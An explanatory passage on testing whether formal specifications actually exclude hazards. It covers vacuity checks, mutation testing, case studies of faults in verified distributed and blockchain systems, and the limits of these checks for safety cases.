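The test is limited as evidence about safety cases because a research proposal describes work that somebody might do, whereas a safety case defends a claim about a system. The answers treated as correct were also expert preferences, which could be wrong. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, from researchers who felt strongly about their choice. Before the discussions and this filtering, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 per cent.

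Models are improving quickly at another part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight research problems and measured how much computing each needed for experiments to reach a given score. A researcher who needs half as much as an expert counts as twice as good. By this measure, the best models' ability has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

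A model that designs experiments can learn from the results that an idea was wrong and try another. But a reviewer of a safety case who overlooks a path to the hazard may not find out until the accident happens. Models are therefore safer to use for suggesting paths, where a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of a human reviewer's time, than for deciding that the list of paths is complete.

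## How to test whether a specification excludes the hazard

Engineers can test a specification with tools, much as they test a program. They can use the checks below to look for statements that hold for the wrong reason or allow more than intended.

### Proofs about events that never happen

Suppose a factory uses a model to prove that "after an alarm, the cutting machine stops within two seconds". In logic, an "if... then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If somebody forgot to connect the alarm to its sensor in the model, the alarm never sounds there, so the proof would succeed even for a machine that cannot stop.

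A vacuity check tests whether a successful proof means anything by trying to prove something false under the same conditions. Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, part of the manual for a tool that verifies financial programs on blockchains, describes a simple version. For each rule, the tool removes the original assertions, adds "assert false" at the end, and tries to prove the rule again. If this second proof also succeeds, no run of the model reaches the end, so the first result is meaningless.

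A related check detects conclusions that cannot be false. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives the example of a rule that a whole number x is either less than 2 or at least 2. Every whole number satisfies this, so the rule passes whatever the program does.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM introduced vacuity checking for hardware designs in 1997. In their experience, typically 20 per cent of properties passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and the cause was always a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the surroundings. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites later studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. For example, a rule about handling an error may pass vacuously because the design never produces that error.

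Undetected vacuity can put large sums of money at risk. Developers had formally verified the code of Notional Finance, a lending service, but in January 2022 a security researcher reported that its contracts counted some collateral twice. According to Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review*, the researcher showed on a local copy of the blockchain how a user could have drained all 26.2 million DAI, a currency pegged to the dollar, from one market. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains that part of the specification was vacuous, so a faulty program could still pass.

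Passing a vacuity check shows little about whether a specification is relevant to the hazard. The check can establish that the alarm sounds at some point in the model, but not that it sounds when somebody's hand is near the blade.

### Changing the program or the specification

A property can be non-vacuous and still allow wrong outputs. Suppose a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. Given 1, 6, 7, 2, the program should return 1, 2, 6, 7. But 1, 42, 100 is also in ascending order, and so is an empty list, so a program that always returns an empty list passes verification. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

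Specifications can also be too strict. If the specification for a sorting program required the output to equal the input, nobody could prove that a working program met it. The failed proof would at least alert the developers, whereas a specification that is too weak lets the proof succeed and gives them no warning.

Mutation testing looks for weaknesses in a specification. In one version, a tool automatically changes the program, keeps the specification the same, and runs the proof again. The tool might delete a line, replace a plus with a minus, or swap the whole program for one that returns an empty list. If the changed program still passes but gives a different output, the specification allows both outputs. A pass doesn't reveal a weakness if the change has no effect on the output, such as replacing x + 0 with x − 0.

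The other version changes the specification instead of the program. Suppose the factory's rule is that after an alarm "the motor is off or the brake is on". A tool replaces "or" with "and", which makes the rule stricter, and the proof still succeeds because the machine always does both. The developers then know that their original rule also allows a machine to brake while its motor is still running, and can decide whether that is safe.

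This second version is closely related to vacuity checking. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* explains that if a system satisfies the changed specification, some part of the original played no role in the proof. For instance, if the alarm never sounds in the model, you can change "stops within two seconds" to "speeds up within two seconds" and the proof will still succeed.

### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

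*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent when messages get lost or a computer crashes.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the search. They read the code and specifications, and tested the servers with a tool that duplicated and reordered messages and interrupted disk writes. When they found a fault in one system, they looked for it in the others. They also looked for faults known from unverified systems.

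| Place of the fault | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network, disk and users | 11 | Deletes the old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
| Verification tools | 3 | Reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | Allows a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Protocols, the rules by which the computers stay consistent | 0 | |

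The absence of protocol faults in the verified systems is evidence that the proofs worked, since four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol faults in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing total fault counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and the researchers studied them through users' bug reports.

Verified code could still fail in a way the proof did not cover. One of the eleven faults in the first row was a crash in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the verified program. The crash happened when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not limit the program's memory use.

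IronFleet's specification did not require the server to recognise repeated requests. Suppose a counter stands at 5 and a user sends the request "add 1". The server does so, but its reply gets lost, so the user's computer sends the request again. The server should recognise the repeat and leave the counter at 6. IronFleet's program did this, but the researchers changed seven lines so that it no longer recognised duplicates. The altered program still passed verification, although it could now raise the counter to 7.

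IronFleet's developers confirmed this but did not consider it a bug. They already knew about the omission and said that the application running on IronFleet could remove duplicates itself, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect such a system to handle duplicates. Both positions are reasonable because the hazard depends on the application. An application that removes duplicates itself is safe with this specification. But if a payment service relies on IronFleet to remove them, a later change to IronFleet could cause a customer to be charged twice, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

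In Chapar, the faulty specification was a check in a photo-sharing example. If a user saw the post "Uploaded", the photo should also have been visible. But the check tested whether the post was empty, right after establishing that it said "Uploaded", so it could never fail. Certora's tool looks for this kind of tautology.

Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that randomly disables parts of a program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. It rediscovered the IronFleet weakness, but slowly. Even when the researchers chose which function to change, it needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function.

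### Ten specification bugs in six verified systems

*IronSpec* combines three checks for specifications in Dafny. A sanity checker looks for outputs that the specification does not restrict and inputs that it never mentions. Mutation makes the specification stricter in small ways and reruns the proof. For the third check, a person writes short proofs about particular inputs and outputs. Goldweber and colleagues applied the checks to six verified open-source systems and found at least one bug in each.

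| System | Bugs | What was wrong with the specification |
|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a solver for logic problems | 2 | Allowed a formula built without regard to the input, and left part of another output open |
| Eth2.0, a model of the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | Left part of an output open |
| Amazon's encryption library | 2 | Allowed encryption and decryption to return a single zero byte |
| QBFT, an agreement protocol for blockchains | 3 | Described attackers wrongly, and left the content of new blocks open |
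| A protocol for sharing an Ethereum validator's work | 1 | Was too vague about what attackers can sign |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Allowed a server that always returns an error |

The sanity checker gave the first hint of five of the ten bugs, the short proofs of three, and mutation of two. The systems' developers confirmed all ten. For the five that the sanity checker flagged, the running code appeared to be correct, so the main danger was that the proof would fail to catch errors in later changes.

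The QBFT bugs are the most instructive for a safety case because two of them were in the environment assumptions. QBFT is meant to keep honest computers in agreement even if some of the others are attackers. The specification wrongly prevented attackers from passing on certain signatures they had received, and wrongly let them use honest computers' signatures they had never received. When the researchers corrected only the first mistake, the two no longer cancelled out and the safety proof failed. The researchers then used the second mistake to construct a case in which the protocol became unsafe. Real attackers cannot obtain signatures this way, so the case does not show that they could break QBFT, but the published proof assumed attackers with different abilities from real ones.

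Mutation also raised false alarms. Of the 61 changed specifications that survived across all the tests, 13 pointed to behaviour the developers had intended to allow.

### Certificates of strength and weakness

A surviving mutation suggests a gap in the specification, but somebody has to investigate to confirm it. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) instead provide evidence that anyone can recheck. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input.

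DafnyCert shows that a specification is weak by producing a second program that also passes verification, and an input for which the two programs give different outputs. In one example, a program calculates how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step is too high. The ladder has a single rung at height 463, and the largest allowed step is 1, so the answer is 462. But the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also passes. Unlike Verus-SpecGym, DafnyCert does this without human-written test cases.

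To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert has to prove that for every valid input x,

if the specification accepts both y₁ and y₂ as outputs for x, then y₁ = y₂.

A small test program can show whether a specification determines a program's result. The test calls the program twice on the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny checks this assertion using only the program's specification, not its code. If Dafny can prove the assertion, the specification allows only one result for each input.

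Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 small verified programs from two public collections. DafnyCert certified 91.3 per cent of them automatically. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 completed all but four of the rest for about $90, and the researchers did those four by hand. A separate validator reruns Dafny on every certificate, so nobody has to trust the agent. In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak.

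These results contradicted 16.3 per cent of the collections' own labels. Some of the disagreement arose because one collection labelled whole files, which can contain several programs. Among its files with only one program, 70.2 per cent of the specifications labelled strong were weak. An AI model wrote those specifications, and the labels recorded what the model had been asked to write. People assigned the labels in the other collection, and they also labelled 19 weak specifications as strong. All the programs were short exercises, so the percentages do not show how common weak specifications are in industry.

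A rule can be strong, in the sense that it allows few outputs, without being safe. A rule that every patient receives exactly twice the maximum dose is strong because it allows only one output. Most safety rules are weak. For example, "no order exceeds the maximum dose" allows many orders, so engineers have to check whether any of them could cause harm.

### Replaying accidents and attacks

Accident records supply harmful outputs to test against a specification. The short proofs in *IronSpec* apply the same test to a specific wrong output instead of an accident. For the weak sorting rule, the tester takes the input 42, 1, 500 and the wrong output 42, 500, and tries to prove in Dafny that the specification rejects this pair. When that proof fails, the tester tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair. This proof succeeds, which confirms the bug in the specification.

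Such proofs are usually easy because they involve specific numbers. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of them for small examples, and 49 needed no extra help from a person. The other 21 needed fewer than two additional lines on average.

For a safety case, engineers would describe a past accident in the specification's terms and check whether the specification forbids it. Singh and colleagues did this for Wi-Fi and showed that models vulnerable to key reinstallation satisfied every property in the standard. The same test on the ten ACAS Xu properties would have shown that the tail chase violates none of them.

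Engineers can also check a specification against a program with a known fault. In *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits tested written rules on financial contracts containing faults that other teams had already found by formal verification. One rule compares the contract's records with the sum of all debts. The firm's testing tool, which tries large numbers of generated inputs, found a violation of this rule in less than a minute on an ordinary computer, so the rule was strong enough to exclude that fault.

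A replay covers only the recorded accident. The first repairs to WPA2 blocked the published attack, and Vanhoef and Piessens then got around them by delaying a different message. Testers should therefore vary the details, such as the order of events or the speeds of the aircraft.

### Testing the deployed system

A specification can pass all these checks and still rest on a mistaken assumption about the outside world. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, found such a mistake in a restaurant's payment system. The system must keep the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company's records consistent, even if a connection fails or a customer taps a card just as the staff cancel the sale.

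Dubray checked a formal model of the system and found seven gaps in how it handled failures. Three of them also occurred when the real code ran against an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service. A single request to the company's own test service then also showed that its replies had a different format from the one the code expected, so an entire recovery procedure could never run.

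The emulator contained the same misunderstanding as the code, so it could not have revealed this no matter how many times it was run. Dubray built and audited the system, and used Claude models for much of the work, so the audit was not independent. But this finding is more credible than a clean result would have been, because it counts against Dubray's own emulator.

The useful tests are therefore those that do not rely on the developers' assumptions. Philipp found the wrong SSH keys by connecting to software that other people had written. Fonseca and colleagues tested the unverified code around the proofs with the kinds of network and disk failure that operating systems allow. These tests, together with their checks on specifications and verification tools, detected 13 of the 16 faults.

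### Hazards that nobody listed

The hospital's rule that no order exceeds the maximum dose would do well in all of these checks:

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | Does the system ever place an order in the model? | Yes |
| Mutation | Does the proof still succeed without the code that enforces the maximum? | No, it fails as it should |
| Replay | Does the rule forbid a past order for twice the maximum? | Yes |
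| Test in the hospital | Does the installed system ever exceed the maximum? | No |

The 82-year-old with failing kidneys would still bleed, even though the checks show that the rule has content and excludes the harm it was written to prevent, an order above the maximum.

Mutation might hint at the hazard. A program that orders 80 per cent of the maximum dose for every patient also satisfies the rule, and a pharmacist seeing this would probably think of kidney disease. But the tool shows only that the rule allows different orders, so someone who knows the danger has to recognise it. Goldweber and colleagues accept that people must always make the final judgement about whether a specification is right.

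If the model describes only drugs and doses, the tools cannot represent this patient's kidney function. Somebody has to add kidney function to the model before anyone can write a rule about it, test whether the rule is strong enough, or replay an accident that involved it.
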